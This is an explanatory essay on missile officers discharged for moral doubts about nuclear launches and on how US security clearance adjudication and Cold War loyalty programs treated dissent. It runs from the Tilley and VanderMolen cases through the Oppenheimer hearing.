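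The discharge was harder to justify, because the Air Force's own regulation did not allow it to punish anyone merely for failing to qualify for nuclear duty. If it could not use a decertified person elsewhere in the same field, it had to retrain that person for another one. Tilley had spoken up because the regulation ordered him to, and Robinson concluded that the Air Force had punished him for obeying an order. Without protection from such treatment, Robinson reasoned, no officer who wanted to stay in the service would admit to a moral objection, and the program would lose the information it needed to keep doubters out. A statement like Tilley's "may and perhaps should cause decertification", but it must then lead to reassignment or retraining, and Tilley was entitled to reinstatement.

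The judge added that if the Air Force had applied its policy uniformly, all 49 separations had violated the same regulation. Under the ruling's one exception, the Air Force could still discharge an officer if there was evidence that he had voiced his objection in order to disrupt the program.

The Air Force had lost such a case before. In 1970 an instructor invited Lieutenant John VanderMolen's class to raise any qualms at once, so that nobody would waste time on training. VanderMolen had just learned that American strategy might involve destroying large population centers and that launch officers would not know their missiles' targets, so he spoke up. A colonel assured him that leaving the course would keep him away from nuclear weapons but would not otherwise endanger his career. The Air Force canceled his promotion within weeks and discharged him in February 1971.

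*John H. Vandermolen, Appellant, v. John C. Stetson* (Bazelon, 1977), a two-to-one federal appeals court decision, ordered VanderMolen's reinstatement. Air Force rules guaranteed him a lawyer, witnesses and a full transcript, but he had none of these before the first panel, whose findings the Air Force then used to discharge him. Because the ruling was based on these missing procedures, it did not settle whether the Air Force could discharge an officer for such doubts if it followed its procedures. All 49 separations that McCoy cited came after the ruling.

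The government did not appeal the Tilley decision. It had agreed that the result would also decide the case of Steven Gifford, who had trained at Vandenberg in 1982, but it went back on that agreement at the Air Force's insistence. The government's lawyer said he personally still thought the Tilley decision settled Gifford's case. In 1991 the court in *Gifford v. United States* agreed with the Tilley ruling and found that the Air Force had denied Gifford due process too. By then Gifford had re-enlisted as a sergeant and was serving in Saudi Arabia in the Gulf War.

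Gifford's account of his training seems to conflict with Tilley's. Tilley learned at his briefing that an unprovoked first strike was against policy. Sixteen months later, at the same base, Gifford learned that the United States might strike first and might hit purely civilian targets, and nobody told him that he had misunderstood. The two briefings may be consistent, since a preemptive strike on an enemy who is about to attack is not unprovoked. But an officer whose willingness to launch depended on the difference would have had trouble finding out what he was agreeing to do.

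These victories gave officers limited protection. Robinson did not rule on Tilley's constitutional arguments, so the protection came from an Air Force regulation, which the Air Force can rewrite. Both men also had to wait about eight years for a court to find that they should have kept their commissions.

### The case for excluding doubters

Nobody in the Tilley case disputed that the Air Force could keep an officer with doubts away from the launch keys, and there are good reasons to let it. Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that nuclear deterrence fails if the other side does not believe the United States will respond in kind. The historian Alex Wellerstein made the same point about Hering, saying that the threat loses credibility if people at the bottom of the chain start making up their own minds.

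Time is also very short. William Perry, defense secretary from 1994 to 1997, estimated that a president would have six or seven minutes to decide whether to launch the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. A crew that stopped to deliberate could lose its missiles.

More deliberation would not help much, because a launch crew does not have the facts. VanderMolen's instructors told him they could not determine the exact targets of the weapons they controlled. An officer willing to fire only in retaliation cannot tell from an underground capsule whether anyone has attacked. He would have to guess, and he could easily refuse a lawful order during a real attack or obey an unlawful one because it came during a crisis. Whether he refused would depend more on his temperament than on the order's legality.

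Lawyers and planners are better placed than a missile officer to judge whether an order is lawful, because they can examine a war plan in peacetime, with the targets in front of them and months to think. The legal presumption that orders are lawful reflects this. An officer who demands to be personally satisfied before obeying is claiming a power that voters gave to the president. Judge Robb, who dissented in VanderMolen's case, thought that a soldier whose obedience to legal orders is "qualified or selective" had no place in the military.

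One can accept most of this without going as far as Robb. The case for keeping a doubter off a launch crew is strong, and he loses very little if the Air Force moves him to another job at the same rank, as its regulation required. VanderMolen had been an excellent intelligence officer, and the panel that removed him from missile training wanted to send him back to intelligence.

### What is left when the doubters have gone

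A crew without doubters checks only whether an order is authentic. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in Hering's day who later studied nuclear command systems, told Radiolab that training conditioned crews "almost like a Pavlovian dog". Such a crew would reject a forged or incomplete order but obey a genuine one from a president who was drunk, deluded or committing a crime, the possibility that worried Hering.

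Hering had asked whether there was a check on the president, and there was none that could stop him. The usual reply is that someone above the missile officer would catch a bad order. McMullen expected the secretary of defense to be the first to urge a president to reconsider, and Wellerstein guessed that if anyone could object, it might be the secretary. But Perry, a former secretary, said that the president does not need the secretary's consent and need not even call him. The president could go ahead even if everyone in the room thought it a bad idea. Lawyers may well have reviewed the plan beforehand, but no one has the authority to overrule the president's decision to carry it out on a given day.

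People further down can nonetheless believe that a check exists. At Gifford's hearing, Lieutenant Colonel Gary Nelson testified that he would launch a missile at a purely civilian target with no military value. He "assumed" and "hoped" that the people giving the order had found some military significance in it, and he called Gifford "useless" for being unable to assume the same. Nelson's position was reasonable for a man in a silo. But if every officer above him makes the same assumption about his own superiors, the order can reach the silo without anybody having checked whether the target has military significance.

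According to Slate, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was reportedly so worried about President Nixon's behavior that he sent word down the chain of command to check with him before carrying out any "unusual orders" from the president. If the report is right, Schlesinger was relying on officers to hesitate around the same time the Air Force was getting rid of Hering.

The claim that deterrence needs complete certainty is also too strong. Suppose one launch officer in 50 would refuse, and the Air Force pairs officers at random. Both members of a crew have to turn their keys, so about 4 percent of crews would fail to launch. An enemy facing the other 96 percent, along with the submarines and bombers, would have little reason to feel safer. Some officers with doubts would still launch if they knew they were retaliating. Tilley objected to offensive use, and VanderMolen had no moral objection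 to striking military bases and weapons factories.

This calculation assumes that refusals are scattered, but they might not be, because an order strange enough to trouble one crew would probably trouble many. That will alarm someone who thinks mainly about deterrence, since the United States has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies, and such an order might seem strange to a missile crew. But if the president has lost his mind, refusals can make much difference only if many crews refuse together.

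The discharges probably did little to ensure that the remaining officers would launch when ordered. Tilley's former supervisor said that doubts were common in missile training, yet the Air Force was discharging only about seven missile officers a year for them. Some of the others must have resolved their doubts, but some may simply have kept quiet, especially after seeing what happened to a classmate who spoke up. If so, a commander would have a force that looked unanimous and no way of knowing who might freeze when the order came.

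An officer's doubts are least useful in a launch capsule, where he has almost no information, and more useful at a headquarters, where staff can see whether missiles are incoming. An officer at a headquarters who receives a launch order with no sign of an attack has a specific reason to question it. Yet the PRP puts officers in both posts in the same category and requires the same "positive attitude" from them. A commander who takes that to mean having no reservations would remove doubters from the posts where their doubts are best informed.

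## How is a security clearance decided, and where does loyalty enter?

A person usually has to see the evidence behind an order to object to it on good grounds, and most of that evidence is classified. An analyst with the right security clearance can open a target file and notice that it describes a fishing boat. If she loses the clearance, she can no longer open the file, she loses any nuclear duties she has, and she probably loses her job.

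The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) set the criteria for every executive branch agency. The Director of National Intelligence, whom the president appoints, issued them as Security Executive Agent. Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, still treated the 2017 guidelines as in force in July 2026. The criteria also apply to "sensitive positions", whose holders could damage national security even if they never see classified information. The criteria do not apply to the president, the vice president, members of Congress or Supreme Court justices.

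### From sponsor to appeal

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An agency, a military service or a company with classified contracts has to sponsor them for a job that requires one. At a company, the facility security officer starts the process, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs (2017).

The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drugs and arrests. One section asks about membership in groups that use terrorism or violence for political ends. Lying on the form is a crime. The government is slowly replacing the SF-86 with a simpler form. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the officials who oversee vetting reform, counts just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026.

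Investigators check the answers. Most of them work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also decides most defense cases. They search records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them. In the same quarter, the average investigation took 57 days at the level that includes Secret clearances and 82 days at the level that includes Top Secret. Most new workers start before the investigation ends, after a quick preliminary check.

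The next step is adjudication, the decision to grant, deny or revoke the clearance. An adjudicator works from the file and normally never meets the applicant. DCSA completed about 722,800 adjudications in fiscal year 2025 (DCSA, 2025). Software handles some of the simplest cases. An earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* says software made more than 102,000 favorable decisions across 34 agencies in 2025.

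If the adjudicator finds a serious problem, the applicant receives a statement of reasons, which lists the alleged facts and the guidelines they fall under. The next step depends on who employs the applicant.

Contractors have the strongest rights. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), a contractor has 20 days to answer in writing and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. A government lawyer must produce evidence for any fact the contractor disputes. The contractor can call witnesses and cross-examine the government's, but must persuade the judge that the clearance is safe to grant. The losing side can appeal to a board that accepts no new evidence. Contractors have this hearing because of *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the department could not take away an engineer's clearance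 without letting him confront his accusers, unless Congress or the president had clearly authorized it.

Military personnel and the department's civilian employees have traditionally had fewer protections than contractors. They reply to the adjudicators in writing, and if they lose they can appeal to a board. They may first appear in person before one of the same administrative judges, but the judge only makes a recommendation to the board. A captain who objects to an order may therefore get a weaker hearing than a contractor in the same office. A 1995 executive order requires other agencies to give employees at least written reasons, a chance to reply and to appear in person, the right to a lawyer at their own expense, and an appeal to a panel.

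The Air Force has cut back these rights for special access programs, which protect its most closely held secrets. Federal News Network (2026) reported in January 2026 that the service had ended hearings in appeals over access to these programs, for contractors as well as its own personnel. Meyer, a specialist the outlet interviewed, expected people to be "a lot more tight-lipped", as they were in the 1960s and 1970s.

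Few people can challenge the merits of a clearance decision in court, because the Supreme Court left that judgment largely to the executive branch in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

### Thirteen guidelines and a rule about doubt

| Guideline | Typical concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad that others could exploit |
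| C. Foreign preference | Serving another country's interests against those of the United States |
| D. Sexual behavior | Criminal, compulsive or exploitable behavior |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, rule-breaking, poor judgment |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or taxes, unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving, drinking on the job |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs, misused prescriptions |
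| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that may impair judgment |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offenses, whether or not anyone brought charges |
| K. Handling protected information | Leaks, careless storage |
| L. Outside activities | Jobs or volunteering that conflict with security duties |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorized access to computer systems |

Each guideline lists facts that may disqualify someone and facts that may mitigate the concern. The adjudicator weighs them under the "whole-person concept", which means considering favorable as well as unfavorable information. Nine factors guide this weighing, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, their motive, and how likely they are to repeat it. The result is supposed to be "an overall common sense judgment", a phrase that also appears in the PRP manual.

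If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it "in favor of the national security", which in practice means against the applicant. Criminal courts resolve doubt in the defendant's favor, because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty one. The clearance rule is cautious because, as in the PRP, a wrong approval can do far more harm than a wrong rejection. The rule works tolerably well for debts, because an applicant can remove the doubt with a bank statement, but it works badly for loyalty because no document can prove it.

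The rule also treats rejection as the safe choice. That makes sense if the only danger is that a cleared person will betray secrets. But if the country also depends on some cleared people to object to unlawful orders, rejecting those people harms security too, and the guidelines include no instruction for adjudicators to weigh that harm.

### What Guideline A names and leaves out

The introduction to the guidelines requires everyone to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States". But under Guideline A there is "no positive test for allegiance", only "negative indicators", so an applicant can fail this requirement but has no way to show that they meet it.

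The first group of indicators covers anyone who takes part in, supports, trains for or advocates sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States. The second covers "association or sympathy" with people who commit or are trying to commit those acts. The last and broadest covers association or sympathy with people or organizations that use or advocate force, or "any other illegal or unconstitutional means", to overthrow or influence a government in the United States, stop officials from doing their duties, take revenge for perceived government wrongs, or stop others from exercising their legal rights.

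Henderson (2019), who writes about clearance cases, reads the guideline as covering unlawful speech and action. He notes that most problems people would call allegiance problems fall under foreign influence or foreign preference instead. The text supports this narrow reading. Like the PRP criteria, it requires allegiance to the country, not to a president or a policy, and its list does not include criticizing the government or refusing an order. The guideline differs in this respect from the loyalty programs that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower created by executive order in 1947 and 1953, although the directive still cites the 1953 order as part of its legal authority.

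However, the guidelines do not explicitly protect lawful criticism or refusing an order in good faith either. They do include explicit protections on other matters. Adjudicators may not draw a negative inference solely from mental health counseling or sexual orientation, and dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone.

The word "sympathy" is also very loose, because it requires no act. Suppose an analyst donates to a group whose members sit in the road to block immigration agents' vans. The sit-in is illegal and its purpose is to stop officials from doing their duties, so on a literal reading the donation could be disqualifying. Most adjudicators would probably overlook the donation. But an administration that saw the group as an enemy could encourage them to read the same words more strictly, without publishing a new rule.

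A refusal fits the guideline less easily. An analyst who declines to prepare a target file uses no force, and she uses "illegal means" only if declining breaks a law. For someone in uniform, that depends on whether the order was lawful, which adjudicators have no special competence to judge. The guideline could even count against someone who obeyed. An officer who followed an unconstitutional order to help break up a lawful protest would have taken part in using unconstitutional means to stop people from exercising their rights.

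### Political judgments under other headings

An official who wanted to remove a critic would have little reason to use Guideline A, because the accusation is very serious and the listed acts are fairly specific. Guideline E, on personal conduct, is much more flexible. It covers "questionable judgment" and "unwillingness to comply with rules and regulations", and it lets adjudicators consider credible adverse information that no other guideline covers, including "any disruptive, violent, or other inappropriate behavior".

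A catch-all category is useful because someone who bullies colleagues and fakes time sheets may be a risk without being in debt, drinking heavily or spying. But a supervisor can also describe an employee as disruptive because she keeps asking for legal advice in meetings. If the adjudicator accepts that description, the decision will cite personal conduct, and the statistics will not show that the dispute was about the law.

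Guideline E also covers secret activities that could damage someone's standing if they became known, since a foreign agent could use them for blackmail. An agency's own intolerance can therefore create the risk. If managers punish people for belonging to an unpopular political group, members have a reason to hide their membership, which leaves them open to blackmail. Telling the employer would remove that risk but expose them to the punishment they feared.

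Adjudicators should take foreign influence seriously because a foreign service can threaten an employee's parents. They must consider which country is involved, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. These assessments change with foreign policy and intelligence, so a cousin abroad can become a greater concern without having done anything. The foreign influence guideline also covers "divided allegiance", a concern that an employee can address by showing deep loyalties in the United States. An adjudicator who thinks loyal Americans support current policy toward the cousin's country might hold an employee's opposition to that policy against them. Some of the evidence may be classified, and the employee may never see it.

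Guideline L covers volunteering for any organization, foreign or domestic, that analyzes or publishes material on intelligence, defense or foreign affairs. As written, it applies equally to a hawkish think tank and an antiwar group, but the security office decides which of them conflicts with the employee's duties.

### An analyst who once said no

Elena, an invented example, is an intelligence analyst at a defense contractor. Eighteen months ago her team leader asked her to prepare target files for strikes on suspected smuggling boats. She wrote back that she believed the strikes were unlawful, asked for a legal review and declined the assignment. The company gave the work to a colleague and reprimanded her in writing. She told no one outside the program. She has a brother in Colombia, whom she has always reported as a foreign contact, and she volunteers for a human rights group that has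 published criticism of the strikes. DCSA learns of the reprimand and reopens her clearance case.

Guideline A should not apply, because she supported no sabotage or violence and her group only publishes reports. Guideline E most obviously applies, because an adjudicator could treat the refusal as unwillingness to follow rules or as a breach of any written commitment she made when the company hired her. Guideline B is relevant because of her brother, and Guideline L because of her volunteering. If she had sent a target file to the group's lawyer, Guideline K would apply too, and that would probably decide the case whatever her motives.

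She could answer the two smaller concerns fairly easily. She has reported her brother, and she can show that her own life is firmly rooted in the United States. The security office may find that the volunteering creates no conflict, or she can stop volunteering.

The refusal is harder to mitigate, even though much of the evidence favors her. It happened once, she was open about it, and the whole-person factors include motive. But the conditions that mitigate bad conduct are mostly written for people who did something wrong, who can acknowledge the behavior and get counseling, or show that it is unlikely to happen again. None covers someone who was right. If an investigator asks whether she would refuse again, an honest yes suggests that the conduct will recur. If she says no, the investigator may not believe her, just as Captain Tilley's commanders did not believe him, and a lie would itself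 count seriously against her.

She also has fewer options than someone with gambling debts, because her case falls under personal conduct. According to Jones, DCSA offers conditional eligibility, a clearance with extra safeguards, only under the guidelines for sexual behavior, finances, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct.

Elena's best argument is that a clearance is about whether she will protect secrets. She disagreed with an order that troubled her deeply and still kept every classified detail inside the program, which is good evidence that she will protect them. A fair adjudicator should clear her, and as a contractor she could put this argument to a judge. But an adjudicator who wanted to remove her could cite Guideline E and the rule on doubt without inventing any facts. She might also never reach the judge. If DCSA suspends her access while it decides, her company may have no work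 for her. If the company lays her off, she has no sponsor, and the case can end without a decision.

### How many people lose a clearance

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) gives the last public count for the whole government. In October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for a clearance, and 2,949,756 of them had access to classified information. More recent Pentagon data, which ClearanceJobs summarized, show about 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal year 2026, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million had access. The two counts are not directly comparable because the Pentagon's leaves out four intelligence agencies and includes some people who have left their jobs.

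Denials and revocations appear to be rare. Jones found that the Defense Department's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or 0.22 percent. This rate is only a rough guide because the total includes vetting decisions unrelated to clearances. Rates also vary widely between agencies. In 2015 the CIA denied 8.5 percent of initial cases and the FBI 0.1 percent, but the FBI could reject applicants earlier without counting them as clearance denials.

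Outsiders can no longer follow the trend in denials, because ODNI blacked out the figures in its 2019 report and, as of July 2026, had not published another edition. ODNI's own data may not show the trend reliably either. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, checked figures from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 42 percent of the adjudication data inaccurate or incomplete.

Most clearance problems involve money. Jones cites a breakdown of 486 denials to contractors in 2017, in which 378 cases involved finances, 102 personal conduct and 33 foreign influence. The breakdown does not list allegiance, which appeared in one of 114 suspensions that year. In Hakamaa's count of 627 more recent cases from the Pentagon's hearings office, financial issues outnumbered all others combined, and the judges upheld most of the denials.

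These figures are strong evidence that the clearance system is not mainly a loyalty test. An ordinary applicant is much more likely to be denied a clearance over unpaid taxes than over unpopular opinions. The figures are much weaker evidence about how the system treats potential refusers. Any case like Elena's would be counted among the 102 for personal conduct, alongside people who lied on their forms. An official could also remove a dozen particular people from sensitive posts without visibly changing totals in the hundreds of thousands.

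### Continuous vetting in 2026

Until recently, most people with a clearance faced a new investigation only every five or ten years. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform program that began in 2018, replaces these periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering the reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

The automated checks draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases, credit reports and public records. Agencies add their own information, such as a supervisor's report. When a check turns up something new, the system alerts security staff, who confirm that it concerns the right person and decide whether it matters. A minor problem may need only an explanation, while a serious one can lead to an investigation, suspended access and a statement of reasons.

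In an earlier report, the Performance Accountability Council gave a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, the 4.18 million people whom DCSA had under continuous vetting in fiscal year 2025 would generate about 47,000 alerts a quarter. DCSA estimates that it now discovers problems three years sooner for people in high-risk positions and seven years sooner for those in moderate-risk ones. Earlier discovery is useful if the problem is a bribe or a drinking habit. But continuous vetting also means that the government can apply a new interpretation of the guidelines to people within weeks instead of at their next review.

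The system is still unfinished. The national security workforce is enrolled, but only 78 percent of all the people the government intends to cover were enrolled by June 2026, and the target for enrolling everyone is September 2028. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor". Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) show that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Some people may therefore spend months under suspicion because a computer flagged them and nobody has had time to investigate. Later upgrades depend on a new computer system that the Pentagon originally expected to finish in 2019, according to GAO (2026).

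A separate ODNI directive, number 5, lets agencies collect and consider public social media posts. Agencies may not demand passwords or make anyone open a private account, and they may use only information relevant to the guidelines. But the guidelines include "sympathy," so an angry post about a war could be relevant, and such a post is easier to find than a foreign bank account.

DCSA is also bringing in AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an agency official who described using AI to make "these little tiny decisions" and then passing the results to a human. This could clear the backlog and give adjudicators more time for difficult cases like Elena's. But the small decisions include what to show the adjudicator. If the software treats a reprimand for refusing an assignment like any other reprimand, the adjudicator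 may see a disciplinary problem and miss the legal objection behind it.

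## How did Cold War loyalty programs and oaths turn vetting into a test of belief?

Rules that followed an 1883 civil service law barred federal officials from asking job applicants about their political opinions. The government checked people's character and presumed that those of good character were loyal, as Rackow (1961) explains in *The Federal Loyalty Program*.

In April 1917, the day after the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson signed a confidential order that let department heads remove employees for their "conduct, sympathies, or utterances". The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which reprinted the order in the 1990s, notes that officials were still excluding people on loyalty grounds in 1921.

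In 1939 Congress barred from federal jobs anyone who belonged to an organization that advocated overthrowing the constitutional government. Representative Martin Dies, who led the House Committee on Un-American Activities, gave the attorney general the names of 1,121 supposedly disloyal people, and the government dismissed two of them.

### Truman's order of 1947

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1946 after a campaign about Communists in government. Two weeks later, President Truman appointed a commission on employee loyalty. *Prelude to McCarthyism* (Goldstein, 2006) reports that Attorney General Tom Clark told the commission that the government employed only about two dozen Communists, but that even one disloyal person was a serious threat. In February 1947, Truman wrote to a governor that the country was "perfectly safe so far as Communism is concerned". Three weeks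 later, he signed the order creating the loyalty program. His adviser Clark Clifford later said his greatest regret from his years in government was not trying harder to kill the program.

The wartime program had investigated existing employees only when someone made a specific allegation. *Executive Order 9835* covered all roughly two million civilians in the executive branch, whether or not they handled secrets. Investigators checked each name against FBI files, and for applicants they also consulted police records, schools, former employers and the files of Dies's old committee. Adverse information about an applicant's loyalty led to a full investigation.

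An employee facing charges went before a loyalty board of at least three people from the same agency. Agencies set up about 150 of these boards. The employee could bring a lawyer and witnesses, appeal to the head of the agency, and then ask a central Loyalty Review Board for an advisory opinion.

To remove someone, the agency needed "reasonable grounds" to believe the person was disloyal. The order did not define disloyalty, but it listed six kinds of evidence. Most concerned what a person had done or advocated, such as spying, leaking documents, serving another government or calling for revolution. The last was membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, any group the attorney general had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive.

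### The Attorney General's list and the unnamed accusers

In the autumn of 1947, 33 Justice Department lawyers spent about six weeks working on the list. By December the department had considered 449 organizations and published about 90 names. It had copied 47 of those names from a secret wartime list without reviewing the cases, and it could no longer find files for some of them. Two officials who drafted criteria for the list wrote that the criteria had to cover activities "which too often reside in the operation of the mind". Goldstein found no evidence that the department adopted their criteria or any others.

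None of the organizations got a hearing. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had warned that hearings would tie the attorney general up in court. Clark, by then a Supreme Court justice, conceded in 1961 that perhaps he should have given the groups hearings. In 1951 the Supreme Court let organizations sue to show they were not Communist, but Rackow points out that an employee still had no way to challenge a listing.

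Several liberals, including Eleanor Roosevelt, had asked the government to publish the Attorney General's list of subversive organizations so that people would know which memberships could get them fired. The request was reasonable, but publication made this personnel tool a national blacklist that state governments, defense contractors and even hotels used to turn people away. The list grew to almost 300 organizations, according to the History News Network's *The Attorney General’s List of Subversive Organizations*.

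Accused employees often did not know who had accused them. The FBI could withhold an informant's name if it certified that secrecy was essential and gave the agency enough information to judge the source. It had a good reason, since an informant inside the Communist Party is of little use once exposed. But the FBI seldom revealed its sources, and board members often did not know them either, so they could not question the accuser and had little chance of telling a well-placed informant from a neighbor with a grudge.

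Dorothy Bailey, a federal employee who belonged to several listed groups, could bring witnesses to her hearing but received no specific charges and never met her accusers. She sued, and in 1950 a federal appeals court held that the president could remove anyone "of whose loyalty he is not completely convinced" without giving a reason. The court treated a government job as a privilege, so losing it was not a punishment that required a trial. The Supreme Court split evenly, which left the ruling in place.

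### From disloyalty to "security risk"

Over 14 years the government made it steadily easier to remove someone:

| Year | What justified keeping someone out |
|---|---|
| 1939 | Membership in an organization advocating overthrow of the government |
| 1947 | Reasonable grounds to believe the person was disloyal |
| 1951 | Reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty |
| 1953 | Employment not "clearly consistent" with national security |

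*Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) made the third change. Boards had previously needed grounds for believing that an employee was disloyal, but now they needed only a doubt, which the employee had to dispel. The State Department had cleared the diplomat John Service in 1945, 1946, 1947 and 1949, but he lost his job under the new standard. The Supreme Court overturned his dismissal in 1957 because the department had broken its own regulations, but it left the standard in place.

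President Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10450* (1953) went further, requiring agencies to ensure that keeping each employee was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". A 1950 law had let 11 sensitive agencies suspend people summarily, and the order extended that law to the whole government. It also abolished appeals to the Loyalty Review Board and required agencies to reopen cases decided under a looser standard. Disloyalty became one item on a list of concerns that also included unreliability, dishonesty, heavy drinking, mental illness and anything that might expose a person to pressure. An amendment that October added invoking the right against self-incrimination to avoid answering a congressional committee's questions about one's own alleged disloyalty.

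A good argument for the broader list is that a loyal person can still be unsafe with secrets. *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ*, an article defending the policy, gives the examples of an official who talks too much after a third martini and a secretary who gossips about her employer's confidential letters. It would be unjust to call either of them disloyal. But agencies did not disclose why they had removed someone, so the public could easily assume that a person fired for drinking was a Communist.

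The new standard also let boards consider what an employee might do in the future. In a hearing quoted in Time's *An Orwellian Glimpse*, a board member asked a woman whether she would tell her supervisor if her brother were connected with certain organizations. She said she did not know, because "some things you don't know until they really happen", but she said she would report sabotage. Nearly a year after suspending her, the agency dismissed her on the ground that her employment was not clearly consistent with national security. It did not have to show that she or her brother had done anything.

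In 1956 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cole v. Young* that agencies could use the summary dismissal procedure only for positions that affected national security. The case concerned an employee of the health and welfare department who had attended meetings of listed organizations. The decision restored the protections that people in ordinary jobs had under other laws, but the Court did not rule that associations were an improper ground for dismissal.

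### How many people lost their jobs

An early count in Time's *Some Were Disloyal* had 2,110,521 employees cleared and 6,344 needing further investigation. Of those 6,344, 883 resigned before a hearing and 44 turned out to be victims of mistaken identity. Loyalty boards had acted on 1,092 cases and recommended dismissing 59 people. By April 1951 the government had dismissed 308 people for disloyalty, and another 3,103 had resigned while under investigation, according to The Press (1951), in *Loyalty Boards in U.S.*

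Ten people resigned for every one the government dismissed. Some may have had something to hide, while others may have been innocent but unable to afford a lawyer or months without pay. The figures don't distinguish between the two groups, so supporters and critics could both cite the resignations as evidence for their view.

Eisenhower's figures are even harder to interpret. In January 1954 he told Congress that more than 2,200 employees had left under the new program, then immediately turned to the Communist Party. Reporters spent months asking how many of the 2,200 were Communists. A later breakdown of 2,727 departures included 429 people with "subversive information" in their files, but the official in charge could not say how many of them had resigned or whether any were Communists. The Air Force's chief security officer offered to bet that as many as 95 percent of its cases were ordinary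 dismissals for unsuitability. *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, lists a later count of 8,008 "security risks," including 5,912 whose cases had nothing to do with loyalty.

Seth Richardson, the first chairman of the Loyalty Review Board, told senators in 1950 that checks on some three million people had not uncovered a single case of espionage. A program can deter spies without catching any, and some who resigned may have been spies. But the boards mostly judged the politics of people whom nobody had accused of spying.

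### How a blackmail argument became a ban on gay employees

In February 1950 a State Department official told senators that the department had removed 91 gay employees as security risks. Congress opened two investigations. Adkins (2016), in *These People Are Frightened to Death*, describes how a committee under Senator Clyde Hoey questioned intelligence officers, police, judges and psychiatrists, but no gay men or lesbians.

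The committee wanted a simple test. Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked the surgeon general whether something like an X-ray could identify homosexuals, and he said no. Psychiatrists told the committee that sexuality varied by degree. Howard Colvin, the acting head of a federal mediation agency, thought that a gay employee could lead a well-adjusted life and that each case should be judged on its own merits. The committee's chief counsel, who wrote its report, dismissed such views as unrealistic.

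The report concluded that gay people were unsuitable for any federal job and emphasized the danger of blackmail. It had little evidence of that danger, and its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who died in 1913. Even if gay employees had often been targets, the risk would have justified asking whether anyone had a hold over a particular employee, not excluding all gay people. The threat of dismissal also gave blackmailers much of their power.

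The ban also covered people who had no secrets to betray. Senator Karl Mundt worried that a gay janitor might bring in a friend who would later become head of a division. Eisenhower's order then listed "sexual perversion" among the things investigators should look for. Even before the order, the FBI had asked police across the country to record on fingerprint cards whether anyone they arrested worked for the government, so a government employee in Washington could lose their career over an arrest in California.

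Adkins reports historians' estimates that between 5,000 and tens of thousands of gay workers lost their jobs. Many others never applied, or turned down promotions that would have brought more scrutiny. The Army Map Service fired Frank Kameny, an astronomer, in 1957. He fought his dismissal up to the Supreme Court, lost, and then helped organize a movement against the policy. The Civil Service Commission dropped the ban in 1975, but people who needed a clearance waited another 20 years for a presidential order protecting them.

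### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, he chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission on whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. The committee opposed a crash program on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, and the physicist Edward Teller lobbied against its advice. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue.

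In December 1953 the Commission, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a letter of charges. Some of the charges concerned his Communist friends and donations before and during the war, and others his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer asked for a hearing, which ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954, before the university president Gordon Gray, the industrialist Thomas Morgan, and the chemist Ward Evans.

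Oppenheimer had four lawyers, who could cross-examine witnesses, so he formally had better protection than Dorothy Bailey, but his hearing was far from fair. The board had studied his FBI file before the hearing began, and his lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when classified matters came up. The FBI had also tapped Oppenheimer's phone and sent Strauss reports about his discussions with his lawyers.

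A news report in Papers Past shows that the board unanimously found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets. Gray and Morgan still voted against him, citing serious disregard for security requirements, susceptibility to influence, a lack of candor in his testimony, and "disturbing conduct" in the hydrogen bomb program. They accepted that he was entitled to his opinion about the bomb, but objected that he had not supported the program enthusiastically after Truman's decision and that other scientists knew it. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes the board as doubting that keeping him was "clearly consistent" with the country's security interests. The phrase "clearly consistent" came from Eisenhower's order.

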